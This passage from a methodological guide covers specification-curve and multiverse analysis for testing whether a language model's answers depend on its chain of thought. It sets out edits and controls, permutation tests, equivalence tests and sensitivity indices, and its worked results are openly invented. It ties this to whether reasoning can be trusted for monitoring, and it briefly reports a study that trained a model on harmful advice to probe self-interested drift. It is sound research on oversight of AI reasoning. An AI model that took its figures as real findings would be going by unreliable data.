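If the original answer has a probability of 0.90 after a control edit and 0.60 after a mistake, $\Delta$ is 30 points, but the most likely answer hasn't changed. If the probabilities on a two-option question are 0.55 after the control and 0.45 after the mistake, $\Delta$ is 10 points, but the most likely answer has changed. Because the two measures can differ in either direction, their averages over many questions may be similar. Both are also in percentage points, so treating them as equivalent is reasonable if a pilot on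 separate questions shows similar averages.

The researcher must then decide which questions to keep. Keeping only those the model first answered correctly ensures that the inserted mistake corrupts reasoning that worked. Pan and Pan found that this filter raised pass rates on their test, but it might also change how often answers change after a control edit, so its effect on $\Delta$ is uncertain. Filtering by chain length can also distort the sample. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* excluded responses with fewer than two steps. Kimi-K2.5 wrote multi-step reasoning for 100% of sentiment questions but only 33% of commonsense questions, which may not be typical of commonsense questions as a whole.

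The last choice is the control edit. A fresh sample measures how much answers vary when the model writes the text again. A paraphrase also includes any effect of having someone else's wording in the chain, so it is a closer match for a mistake written by a second model. But a paraphrase can damage the reasoning, as Resck and colleagues' paraphrases apparently did. If a mistake changes 20% of answers, a paraphrase 12% and a fresh sample 7%, $\Delta$ is 8 points with the paraphrase as the control and 13 with the fresh sample. It is uncertain which baseline is better.

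### A set of 56 specifications

Here is one way to turn these choices into a set:

| Choice | Options in the example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of edit | Truncation, filler, mistake | Separate curves for removing and corrupting; truncation and filler also reported separately |
| Position and size | Halfway through the chain; mistakes affect one step | Fixed |
| Who writes the mistakes | A second model | Fixed |
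| Later text after a mistake | Rewritten by the model, or deleted before asking for the answer | Reported separately |
| Answer prompt | Two wordings | Varied together |
| Sampling | The developer's recommended temperature, the same number of samples throughout | Fixed |
| Outcome measure | Likeliest answer changed, fall in probability | Varied together |
| Questions kept | All, or only those first answered correctly | Reported separately |
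| Control edit | Fresh sample (resample), paraphrase | Reported separately |

There are four possible edits to the reasoning: truncation, filler, a mistake with the text after it regenerated, and a mistake without regeneration. The answer prompt, outcome measure, questions and control each have two options, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 specifications.

Each control has to match its edit. For a mistake, the model or a paraphraser rewrites the same step without corrupting it, and the model then continues or answers at once, as it did after the mistake. If the model answered at once in only one of the two runs, $\Delta$ would include the effect of cutting the chain short. For truncation, the model finishes the chain from either the original first half or a paraphrase of it. For filler, the model writes a whole new chain, since there is no reasoning left to paraphrase. That rules out the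 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications that pair filler with a paraphrase, leaving 56.

The curve for removing reasoning has 24 of the 56 specifications, 16 that use truncation and 8 that use filler. The curve for corrupting reasoning has the other 32, with 16 for each of the two kinds of mistake.

Applying the rule strictly would divide the set into 14 groups of 2 × 2 = 4 interchangeable specifications, because only the answer prompts and outcome measures count as equivalent. Using two curves is a compromise that makes the results easier to read, but the researcher should also report the median for each of the 14 groups, so that readers who disagree about an uncertain choice can find the results they trust.

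### Poor specifications can hide a real effect

Critics of multiverse analysis worry that bad specifications will far outnumber good ones. If a researcher treats five choices between two options as arbitrary, but one option in each is better, only 1 of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, only 1 of 243 (0.4%) does.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrate the problem using simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation increases depression with a standardised effect of 0.20. They first combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for extreme values into 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some positive and some negative. A reader would probably have concluded that inflammation had no effect on depression.

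Half of those specifications controlled for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared effect distorts the relationship between its causes. After sorting their choices, Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only 12 specifications, six that controlled for fatigue and six that didn't. The estimates were between 0.14 and 0.16 without the fatigue control, all of them significant, and between −0.04 and 0.01 with it, none of them significant.

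The sorting removed 99% of the specifications but didn't settle the main disagreement. Del Giudice and Gangestad knew which set was right because they had created the data. A researcher working with real data would have needed other evidence about what causes fatigue. Even so, two small sets whose results differ for a clear reason are more useful than a median of 0.01.

The same thing could happen with edits to reasoning. Suppose all 24 specifications for removing reasoning put $\Delta$ near 15 points. A researcher then adds three more places to truncate, all near the end of the chain, where the model has usually already written its answer. This adds 48 specifications with $\Delta$ near zero, so the median of all 72 falls close to zero, even though the model hasn't changed.

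### Who decides what goes in

A researcher can choose which versions of the test to run so that she gets the result she wants. Even without bad intentions, different teams can choose versions that lead to different conclusions. Orben and Przybylski used a specification curve to argue that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues ran their own on the same datasets and reported a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media. The two teams disagreed partly about which question to ask.

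Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers who use their rule have to justify each classification with theory or evidence, which others can then dispute. But Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common, as they are in the example above, and warn that researchers may call options equivalent because the results are convenient. Preregistering the classifications and the reasons for them would make that harder.

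Short and colleagues call it a misconception that multiverse analysis makes preregistration unnecessary. For the 56 specifications, a preregistration should state the estimand, the options and how they are classified, the excluded combinations, the minimum standards for edits and answers, and the statistic for testing the whole curve.

A plan written before the test is run can also state how large an effect the researcher expects. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers corrupted a robot's instructions, which reduced its success rate to 11.5%. Giving it the correct chain of thought while leaving the instructions corrupted raised the rate to 59.3%. The reasoning mattered, but much less than the researchers had expected. They had predicted that success would end up only 5 to 15 percentage points below its normal level, and it was still 38 points below. Without that prediction,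 the increase could look like strong evidence that the robot was following its reasoning.

Preregistration is easier in one way for researchers who study language models, because they can generate new data after they register. A researcher studying hurricane deaths can't do that on demand. But a language model researcher can also easily run all 56 specifications in private, drop the inconvenient ones and register the rest. Using new questions for the registered test wouldn't fully solve this problem, since similar questions would probably give similar results.

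In *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues propose having a crowd choose the specifications, because a single team can still selectively add or leave some out. They demonstrate the approach with a project in many languages on semantic priming, the effect where reading one word speeds up recognition of a related word. A crowd can still share a field's habits, though. If everyone who studies chains of thought is used to inserting text from a second model, asking more of them won't reveal whether such edits work.

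### Counting specifications is not weighing evidence

Suppose all 32 specifications that corrupt the reasoning show dependence and none of the 24 that remove it do. The useful finding would be that the model follows wrong reasoning but doesn't need its reasoning to answer. The overall share showing dependence, 57%, is less useful because it varies with how many options the researcher listed. If she added a third kind of mistake with the same 16 combinations, and it gave the same result, the share would rise to 48 out of 72, or 67%.

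Specifications in a multiverse overlap and may not be equally credible, so a result that appears more often isn't necessarily more likely to be right. People tend to assume it is, a mistake that Rohrer and colleagues discuss under the name "illusion of probability". The name comes from a 2022 survey of multiverse reports by Hall and colleagues.

Hall and colleagues recommend treating any result that appears even once as possible. This avoids counting specifications, but it gives a single one a lot of influence. If 31 of the 32 corruption specifications put $\Delta$ near 12 points and one puts it at zero, zero remains possible unless someone can explain what is wrong with that one, so it is worth examining closely. Careful selection also matters more under this rule, because one poorly chosen specification could make a solid finding look doubtful.

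### When developers hide the reasoning

To run all 56 specifications, a researcher needs to read the raw chain of thought, replace part of it, and have the model continue as though it had written the new text. For the half that use probabilities, she also needs the probability of each answer. She can do all of this with open-weight models. But the developers of many leading models show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. Editing that summary wouldn't test causal dependence, because the model didn't use the summary to reach its answer.

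*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tested closed models by removing one step from their visible responses and pasting the remaining steps into a new prompt that asked for an answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. The answers seem to depend strongly on the displayed steps, but those steps may differ from the model's hidden reasoning. A reasoning model can also do more hidden reasoning before it answers the new prompt.

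The paper proves that its score measures the causal effect of each step, assuming that the model treats the pasted steps as a genuine reasoning trace. The paper calls this assumption its key limitation. If the assumption is false, the test measures how a model uses reasoning supplied in a prompt. That is a different estimand, so the results should go on a separate curve.

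## Running the versions, drawing the curve and testing it against chance

Suppose a researcher runs the 56 specifications on an open-weight model, using 200 multiple-choice questions. The model writes 10 chains of thought for each question, and she applies every edit and every control once to each chain. The results in this example are invented.

### From one question to one estimate

In one of the 56 specifications, a second model inserts a mistake into a step of the reasoning, and the model under test rewrites everything after that step. The control is a fresh sample of the same step. The researcher uses the first of her two answer prompts, counts how often the most likely answer changes, and keeps all the questions.

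On the triangle question, 4 of the 10 answers change after the mistake and 1 of the 10 changes after the control. The estimate for this question is the difference between the two rates:

$$d_q = \frac{4}{10} - \frac{1}{10} = 0.3$$

On another question, no answers change after the mistake and one changes after the control, so $d_q = -0.1$. The estimate for the whole specification is the average over all $n$ questions:

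$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} d_q$$

Across the 200 questions, the mistake changes 420 of the 2,000 answers (21%) and the control changes 180 (9%), so the estimate is 12 percentage points.

She can estimate the uncertainty in that figure with a method for comparing two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the models on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. She can do the same with an edit and its control. Some questions get unstable answers regardless of what she does to the reasoning, and comparing each question with itself cancels much of that instability. If the standard deviation of $d_q$ is 0.27, the standard error is $0.27/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.019$, or 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16 points.

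Half of the specifications keep only chains that originally led to a correct answer, so one question might have ten usable chains and another only two. The researcher should still average within each question before averaging across questions, so that a question with ten chains doesn't count five times as much as one with two. Questions with no usable chains drop out of these specifications.

### What the runs cost

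The specifications can share most of their text. The researcher can use the same output to check whether the likeliest answer changed and to measure how far its probability fell. Keeping only the correct chains also requires no new output. Adding a second answer prompt requires another short request at the end of each text, but no new reasoning.

For each original chain, the 56 specifications require the model's answers after 12 texts: the original chain, the truncated chain and its two controls, the filler and its control, and six texts for the mistakes (the mistake and its two controls, each with and without the later reasoning). Using two answer prompts with each text makes 24 short requests per chain.

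| Type of call | For each original chain | For 200 questions with 10 chains each |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test writes reasoning | 7 | 14,000 |
| A second model writes a mistake or paraphrase | 3 | 6,000 |
| The model under test gives an answer | 24 | 48,000 |
| Total | 34 | 68,000 |

If she ran each specification separately, with its own chains and controls, she would need 688,000 calls. Sharing them across specifications cuts that by about 90%, but one odd chain can then affect all 56 estimates, and the test of the curve has to account for this.

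She can save more by using fewer chains per question. Miller separates the uncertainty into two parts, which here are real differences between questions and random differences between chains for the same question. With $K$ chains for each of $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{chains}}/K}{n}}$$

If the two variances are 0.058 and 0.168, the standard error is the 1.9 points given above. If she spread the same 2,000 chains over 400 questions, with 5 chains each, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points. Using 100 chains for each of the original 200 questions would take ten times as many chains and reduce it only to 1.7 points.

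This calculation assumes that she wants to generalize from her 200 questions to others of the same kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that someone who cares only about a fixed set of questions can ignore the variation between questions. For her 200 alone, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

Fifty-six specifications are few enough to run in full. When a set is too large, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset of perhaps a few thousand. Language models can reach that point much sooner, because any choice made before the original chain multiplies the number of calls needed after it. If the researcher had 20 equally good wordings of the instruction to reason, she would have 20 × 56 = 1,120 specifications and need 1.36 million calls.

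Drawing 5 wordings at random and running all 56 specifications with each takes 340,000 calls. That is less compute than drawing 280 of the 1,120 at random, since that draw would probably include all 20 wordings and she would have to generate chains for each. The drawback is that 5 wordings give only a rough idea of how much the wording matters. Either way, she should make the draw before seeing any results.

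### Reading the two curves

The researcher draws one curve for removing the reasoning and another for corrupting it. Each number below is the median, in percentage points, of four specifications that differ only in the answer prompt and the outcome measure.

| Edit | Chains kept | Control: fresh sample | Control: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | All | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Truncation | First answer correct | 2.5 | −0.5 |
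| Filler | All | 8.0 | – |
| Filler | First answer correct | 6.0 | – |
| Mistake, later text rewritten | All | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistake, later text rewritten | First answer correct | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Mistake, immediate answer | All | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Mistake, immediate answer | First answer correct | 24.0 | 21.0 |

The 24 estimates for removing the reasoning run from −1.5 to 9.0, with a median of 4.0, and 21 of them are positive. The 32 estimates for corrupting it run from 5.0 to 25.0, with a median of 15.0, and all are positive. Within each group of four, the estimates differ by no more than 2 points, which supports treating the answer prompts and outcome measures as equivalent. Their dots in the lower panel are scattered along the whole curve.

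Other choices cluster at the ends of the removal curve. The six highest estimates all use filler. The four lowest, including all three negative ones, use truncation with a paraphrase as the control and keep only chains that first led to a correct answer. In these four, answers change about as often after a paraphrase as after truncation. The model may not need the second half of its reasoning on those questions, or the paraphrases may have damaged the reasoning. The curve can't distinguish between these explanations, but the researcher can use it to choose which texts to read.

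The lower panel can also mislead when some combinations are missing. Filler has a median of 7.0 and truncation 2.75, a gap of 4.25 points. But filler appears only with the fresh-sample control, which gives higher estimates. Among the versions that use that control, the median for truncation is 3.75, so the gap is 3.25 points.

The estimates on the corruption curve form two separate groups, with medians of 8.5 when the model rewrites the later text and 21.5 when it has to answer immediately. The groups most likely differ because a model that keeps writing can repair the mistake. No estimate lies between 12 and 18, so the overall median of 15 doesn't describe any version of the test. The researcher should report the two group medians, as she planned for a choice she had classified as uncertain.

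*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an "estimate-centric" reading of a multiverse, which focuses on the spread of the results, from a "specification-centric" one, which focuses on the choices behind them. According to the paper, scholars tend to favour the specification-centric reading, but current plots support it poorly. In this example, a reader who looked only at the estimates would remember 15 and miss the two groups visible in the specifications.

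A curve's range differs from a confidence interval. All the specifications use the same 200 questions, so they could agree closely and still be wrong about other questions.

Both outcome measures here are in percentage points, so they can share a panel. If the researcher added the fall in log probability, she would need a separate panel for it, because sorting log and percentage-point results together would produce a meaningless order. A fall in an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 is 30 points, or 0.41 on a natural-log scale. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is only 1 point, but 0.69 on the log scale.

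### Shuffling the labels within each question

To test a curve against chance, the researcher asks how often she would get a median this far from zero if the edits changed answers no more than the controls did. In that case, the labels "edit" and "control" would be interchangeable, so she can swap them at random, much as Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names of hurricanes.

She flips a coin for each question. If it lands heads, she swaps the two labels on all of that question's results, which reverses the sign of $d_q$, so the triangle question's 0.3 would become −0.3. If it lands tails, she leaves the labels as they are. After 200 flips, she recalculates all 24 estimates on the removal curve and records their median, then repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The filter for correct chains stays the same because it depends only on the original answers.

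Each coin flip has to apply to every specification, because a question whose answers change easily tends to raise or lower many of the estimates together. If she flipped a separate coin for each specification, those movements would partly cancel out, the shuffled medians would bunch too closely around zero, and the real median would look more unusual than it is.

In 12 of the 1,000 shuffles, the median is at least 4.0 points from zero in either direction. The p-value is

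$$p = \frac{12 + 1}{1{,}000 + 1} = .013$$

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why 1 has to be added to both numbers. If there is no real effect, the observed result is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,001 results, so the chance that it ranks 13th or higher is 13/1,001. Dividing 12 by 1,000 makes the p-value slightly too small, and the same method would give zero if no shuffle reached the observed result. In the paper's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them.

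For the corruption curve, none of the 1,000 shuffles reaches 15.0, so $p = 1/1{,}001 \approx .001$. More shuffles would show whether the true $p$-value is smaller. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, the guide to a popular software package, recommends at least 1,000 shuffles and preferably 10,000. Shuffling takes little compute here because it only rearranges saved results.

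Shuffling suits this experiment better than it suits many others. In *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024) object that simple shuffling is valid only when the variable of interest is unrelated to the other variables in the analysis, which usually requires a fully balanced experiment. The 56 specifications meet this condition because every chain receives both the edit and its control.

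The p-value is still approximate. Some specifications compare the same truncated chain with two different controls, so one coin flip doesn't exactly match one relabelling of all the texts. Girardi and colleagues prove that flipping signs in this way becomes accurate as the number of independent units grows, so with 200 questions the error should be small.

### Why questions are the units

The ten chains for a question share whatever makes that question easy, familiar or confusing, so they are not independent evidence about the model. If the researcher treated her 2,000 pairs of results as independent, she would get a standard error of about 1.1 points for the mistake specification instead of 1.9. Miller found a similar problem in real evaluations that ask several questions about each passage. On one reading test, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

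Suppose the researcher had only one question, with ten answers after the edit and ten after the control. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 answers into two groups of ten, so she could get a p-value as low as 1 in 184,756 by shuffling individual answers. That would be strong evidence that the edit matters on that question, but not that it matters on any others.

By contrast, suppose she has ten questions, with one edit and one control for each. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to assign the labels, and the real assignment is one of them, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/1,024, or about .001, however many times she shuffles. If she counts extreme results in both directions, the minimum is twice that. Generating more chains for the same ten questions makes each $d_q$ more precise but doesn't change the number of possible assignments.

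In practice, the limit is often stricter. If she scores only whether the answer changed, the edit and control will often give the same result on a question, and swapping identical results doesn't change the outcome. If they differ on only 4 of the 10 questions, the swaps produce $2^4 = 16$ distinct outcomes, so p can't be lower than 1/16, or .0625. That is above the usual .05 threshold, even if the edit changes all four answers and the control changes none.

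Standardised effect sizes can become very large when researchers use repeated runs as the units of analysis. In some of its tests, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared methods across three runs. Because the runs barely differed from one another, one effect size came out above 30, when 0.8 is conventionally large. The paper warns against interpreting this figure in the usual way, and says that a better design would compare results on each of the 5,000 problems, which would need no further calls to the model.

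Questions that are versions of one another count together as one unit. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured changes in how models behave after further training. One set of 180 prompts consisted of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so Kaplan counted 30 units. The researcher should do the same if her 200 questions include, say, several perimeter problems that differ only in their numbers.

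### What a small p-value shows

The removal curve's result (p = .013) is evidence that some of the edits change some answers more often than their controls do. It doesn't show that all 24 specifications detect an effect. Filler alone could produce a result like this, even if truncation had no effect. The R-universe guide warns that a joint test is futile when the specifications aren't interchangeable, and its developers held off adding one to the package for that reason. The researcher should therefore also test truncation and filler separately.

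A small p-value also doesn't mean that the effect is large. With 20,000 questions instead of 200, a median effect of half a percentage point would probably be significant. At that size, removing the reasoning changes only one more answer in 200 than a harmless edit does, and few people would say that such reasoning drives the model's answers.

The median also doesn't show how the effect is distributed across questions. An average of 4 points could mean that removing the reasoning slightly destabilises every answer, or that the model depends heavily on its reasoning for one question in 20, with an effect of 80 points, and not at all for the other 19. The difference matters to someone who monitors the model, especially if the one question in 20 requires careful planning. A histogram of $d_q$ would help to distinguish the two cases.

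Even a large effect with a tiny p-value is evidence only of causal dependence, not that the chain discloses what influenced the answer.

### Claiming that the dependence is negligible

A large p-value isn't evidence that a model ignores its reasoning, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect. To make that claim, the researcher first has to choose a smallest effect of interest, the size below which an effect wouldn't matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises making this choice before seeing the data and justifying it on practical grounds. In a study that edits the reasoning, she could ask what share of answers would have to depend on the stated reasoning before a developer would trust it for monitoring. Suppose she chooses 5 percentage points.

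An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects of 5 points or more in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against $\Delta \le -5$ and the other against $\Delta \ge 5$. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she can call the effect negligible by her own standard. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

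She can also test whether an effect is larger than 5 points by checking whether the whole 90% interval lies above 5. To get an interval for a median, she draws 200 questions at random from her 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the curve. She does this several thousand times and takes the middle 90% of the medians.

| Result | Median | 90% interval | Conclusion for a threshold of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
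| Removing the reasoning | 4.0 | 1.4 to 6.6 | Could be above or below the threshold |
| Mistake, later text rewritten | 8.5 | 5.5 to 11.5 | Above the threshold |
| Mistake, immediate answer | 21.5 | 17.9 to 25.1 | Above the threshold |
| Truncation, paraphrase control, first answer correct | −0.5 | −3.3 to 2.3 | Negligible |

The removal curve is significantly different from zero, but the researcher still can't say whether the effect is large enough to matter. She could have anticipated this. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which Kaplan calls the minimum detectable drift. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the smallest effect a single specification would reliably detect is a little above 5 points. Halving that threshold would take four times as many questions.

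The last row of the table needs care because that group had the lowest median of the 14. The result would stand if the researcher had planned to test that group, but if she picked it after seeing the results, she has to allow for the 13 others she could have picked. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by 14. This widens the interval to between −5.1 and 4.1, so the result no longer counts as negligible.

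She doesn't need that correction to claim that the effect is negligible in all 14 groups, because every group would have to pass, not just one lucky one. That claim clearly fails here.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a threshold of 5 percentage points to test whether eight models were equivalent, then repeated the tests with 3 and 7. A similar check would help here. At 3 points, even the uncorrected result in the last row would fail, because its interval extends to −3.3.

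*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest threshold that each result would pass. The paper calls these figures exclusion bounds, not evidence of equivalence, because they come from the data. The last row's exclusion bound is 3.3 points. It is useful to report when nobody chose a threshold in advance, but the researcher shouldn't then claim that 3.3 points was the smallest effect she cared about.

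A finding of equivalence applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and checked whether this made it more self-interested. When the model reasoned before answering, its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 1.4. That would pass an equivalence test with a threshold of 5 points. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower.

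### Naming single specifications

After seeing the removal curve, the researcher will want to say which specifications show an effect. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, 13 of the 24 are significant on their own. She can't simply report those 13, because the more tests she runs, the more likely it is that at least one is significant by chance. The joint test can't identify which specifications show an effect, since it only supports the claim that at least one does.

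Girardi and colleagues' method, PIMA, addresses this problem. Applied to the removal curve, it works as follows:

1. Divide each of the 24 estimates by its standard error, so that noisy and precise specifications are comparable.
2. Flip a coin for each question, as before, and recalculate all 24 ratios.
3. Record only the largest ratio, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat many times. A specification's adjusted p-value is the share of rounds, counting the real data as one, in which the largest ratio is at least as big as that specification's own.

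The test therefore compares each specification's ratio with the largest ratio that chance produces anywhere on the curve. If that largest ratio exceeds 2.6 in only 5% of shuffles, an estimate needs to be at least 2.6 × 1.9 ≈ 4.9 points, and 10 of the 24 qualify. The researcher can claim an effect in any of these 10, even though she chose them after seeing the results, and the chance that at least one of the claims is false is at most about 5%.

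A standard Bonferroni correction, which divides .05 by 24, would leave only seven specifications significant. It has to be valid however the tests are related, so it doesn't account for how much the specifications overlap. PIMA is less strict because each coin flip applies to every specification, which preserves the overlap.

The ten qualifying specifications include all eight that use filler. The other two use truncation with all the chains and a fresh sample as the control. The researcher can therefore say that replacing the reasoning with filler changes answers more than the control does, whichever answer prompt, outcome measure and set of chains she uses. For truncation, the result depends on her other choices. There may still be real effects in the 14 specifications that didn't qualify, but they were too small to detect.

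Girardi and colleagues demonstrated PIMA on a survey of 2,268 people in Italy about their willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. They tried three ways of including each of four background variables in the analysis, which gave 3⁴ = 81 specifications. They found a difference between people surveyed before and after the 2020 lockdown in all 81, even after adjustment. The difference between people surveyed during and after the lockdown held in only 29, which included all 27 specifications that assumed age had a straight-line effect. The adjusted p-values can't show whether that assumption is right. If it isn't, all 27 results could be false.

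When their simulations left two relevant background variables out of every specification, more than 30% of the tests detected an effect that didn't exist, and the combined test was just as unreliable. The equivalent mistake in a test of reasoning would be a badly matched control. PIMA could then flag specifications that had only measured the effect of cutting the chain short.

The original method also assumes independent observations, so the researcher shouldn't give it 2,000 separate pairs of results. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends the method to grouped data by summarising each group and then flipping the sign of each group's contribution. In this test, averaging the chains for each question accounts for the grouping in a similar way. In the paper's example, a survey of 5,325 older Italians, chronic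 illness was significantly associated with disability in a third of 48 specifications before adjustment and in none afterwards. In some of the 48, people with more illnesses appeared to be less disabled.

With either method, adding specifications can make real effects harder to find. Girardi and colleagues note that specifications with no chance of detecting an effect have this drawback, although they don't cause more false claims. If the researcher added truncations close to the end of the chain, a large ratio would be more likely to occur by chance, and the threshold would rise above 4.9 points. One of the filler estimates is exactly 5.0, so even a small rise could remove it from the list.

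## Finding which choices and assumptions the result depends on

The dots under a specification curve give a rough idea of which choices matter. Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each one matters by dividing the variation in the estimates among the choices that cause it. Engineers and scientists mostly use it on computer simulations with uncertain inputs. A researcher testing written reasoning can use the same arithmetic, with her choices as the inputs and the estimate as the output.

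### What changing one choice at a time misses

A quicker way to find the important choices is to start from one version of the test, change a single choice, change it back, and move on to the next. With nine choices of two options each, this takes 10 runs instead of 512. But it gives the wrong answer when choices interact, meaning the effect of one depends on another.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changing both the type of inserted error and the task had a much larger effect than the sum of the separate changes. With misleading statements in school maths, the rate of wrong answers was 6.5%. Switching only the error type to wrong numbers lowered it to 3.9%, and switching only the task to hard arithmetic raised it to 18.6%. Adding these two changes to the starting rate predicts 16.0% for wrong numbers in hard arithmetic (6.5 − 2.6 + 12.1), but the measured rate was 64.5%.

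### The first-order and total indices

Let $Y$ be the estimate and $X_i$ the option picked for choice $i$. The first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

To measure how much the result depends on choice $i$, the researcher averages the estimates for each option of that choice, then compares the variance of those averages with the variance of all the estimates. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

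The total index adds every interaction that involves the choice:

$$T_i = \frac{E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

$X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the choices except $i$. The researcher holds those fixed, measures how much the estimate varies as choice $i$ changes, and averages this over every setting of the others. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) credits the mathematician Ilya Sobol' with the approach, and Homma and Saltelli with extending it to the total index. $T_i$ is never smaller than $S_i$, and *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) treats the gap between them as a measure of the choice's interactions with the other choices.

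In the example above, the four rates have a variance of 594.5. Wrong numbers average 34.2% and misleading statements 12.55%, and the variance of those two averages is 117.2, so the first-order index for the type of error is 117.2/594.5 = 19.7%. The variance between the two types is 1.7 within school maths and 526.7 within hard arithmetic. These two variances average 264.2, so the total index is 264.2/594.5 = 44.4%.

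### Eight tasks and two tests

The table of AOCs from Lanham and colleagues has one number for each combination of eight tasks and two tests. If every cell gets equal weight, a reader can divide up the table's variation by hand.

The 16 numbers average 0.187. Averaging the two tests for each task gives 0.48 for AQuA, 0.285 for LogiQA and so on, down to 0.045 for ARC Easy. Averaging over the tasks gives 0.149 for truncation and 0.225 for mistakes. The rest is subtraction:

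| Source of variation | How to calculate it | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Variance of all 16 numbers | 0.01838 | 100% |
| Task | Variance of the 8 task averages | 0.01683 | 91.6% |
| Test | Variance of the 2 test averages | 0.00145 | 7.9% |
| Interaction | What remains | 0.00010 | 0.5% |

The shares for task and test are their first-order indices. Adding the interaction to each gives the total indices, 92.1% and 8.4%.

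The interaction is small because switching from truncation to mistakes adds a similar amount to every task. Its typical size is about 0.01, which is the smallest difference the printed table can show. The table has no margins of error, so the interaction could be noise.

The choice of test can matter even if it accounts for a small share of the variation. Switching from the truncation test to the mistakes test more than triples the AOC for ARC Easy, from 0.02 to 0.07. The test's share is small because the AOC varies much more between tasks.

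### Twelve models and three scoring methods

Young used three methods to score how often each of 12 models acknowledged hints, giving 36 rates. The variance of these rates is 353.04 squared percentage points. Differences between the models' averages account for 282.31 of this (80.0%), and differences between the scoring methods' averages account for 26.86 (7.6%). The remaining 43.87 (12.4%) is interaction between model and scoring method.

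If model and scoring method did not interact, a stricter method would lower every model's rate by the same number of points, so their order would stay the same. Qwen3.5-27B averages 88.2% across the three methods and OLMo-3.1-32B averages 73.1%, so without an interaction Qwen would lead by 15.1 points under each method. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, OLMo leads by 12.7 points, a shift of 27.8 points due to the interaction.

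The share that matters therefore depends on the reader's question. Someone who only wants to rank the models can ignore the 7.6% and focus on the 12.4%. Someone asking whether a particular model acknowledges at least 80% of hints needs the total index for the scoring method, which is 20.0%.

An interaction can change the order of two models or just widen the gap between them. Rankings are most likely to change when models have similar averages.

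### What the shares depend on

These percentages describe a particular table and can change a lot when someone adds or removes an option. Removing AQuA from Lanham and colleagues' table raises the test's share from 7.9% to 21.2%. The share rises because the remaining tasks are much more alike, while the average difference between the two tests stays at 0.076.

Removing one of Young's scoring methods also changes the shares. The patterns-only method overlaps heavily with the panel method, so there is a reasonable case for leaving it out:

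| Source of variation | All three scoring methods | Without patterns only |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Scoring method | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Interaction | 12.4% | 10.0% |

How to weight the cells is also a choice. Weighting every cell equally treats all models alike, although Young had 1,308 cases for one model and 554 for another.

Sampling noise raises some cells and lowers others at random, so it can look like an interaction. This probably isn't a serious problem in Young's data. If the cases were independent, noise would add about 2 squared points to the variance of a typical rate. Up to five cases can come from the same question, which could raise the noise variance to about 10 at most, less than a quarter of the 43.87 for the interaction. A study with 50 cases per model would have far more noise.

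### Applying the indices to the 56 specifications

In the invented example with 56 specifications, the curve for corrupting the reasoning includes every combination of options. Its eight group medians have a variance of 46.0. Whether the model rewrites the later text or answers immediately accounts for 91.8% of that variance, and the choice of control accounts for 6.7%.

Keeping only the chains that first led to a correct answer has a first-order index of 0.1%. This filter lowers the estimates by 1 point when the model rewrites the text and raises them by 2 points when it answers immediately, so the effects nearly cancel on average. Its total index is higher, at 1.4%, but still small. A researcher who wants to save computation by fixing a choice in her next study should check the total index first, because a first-order index near zero can result from opposite effects that cancel out.

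The variation in the curve for removing the reasoning is harder to attribute to individual choices because the standard formulas assume the choices are independent, and filler never appears with the paraphrase control. The simplest solution is to analyse the 16 truncation specifications on their own, since they form a complete grid.

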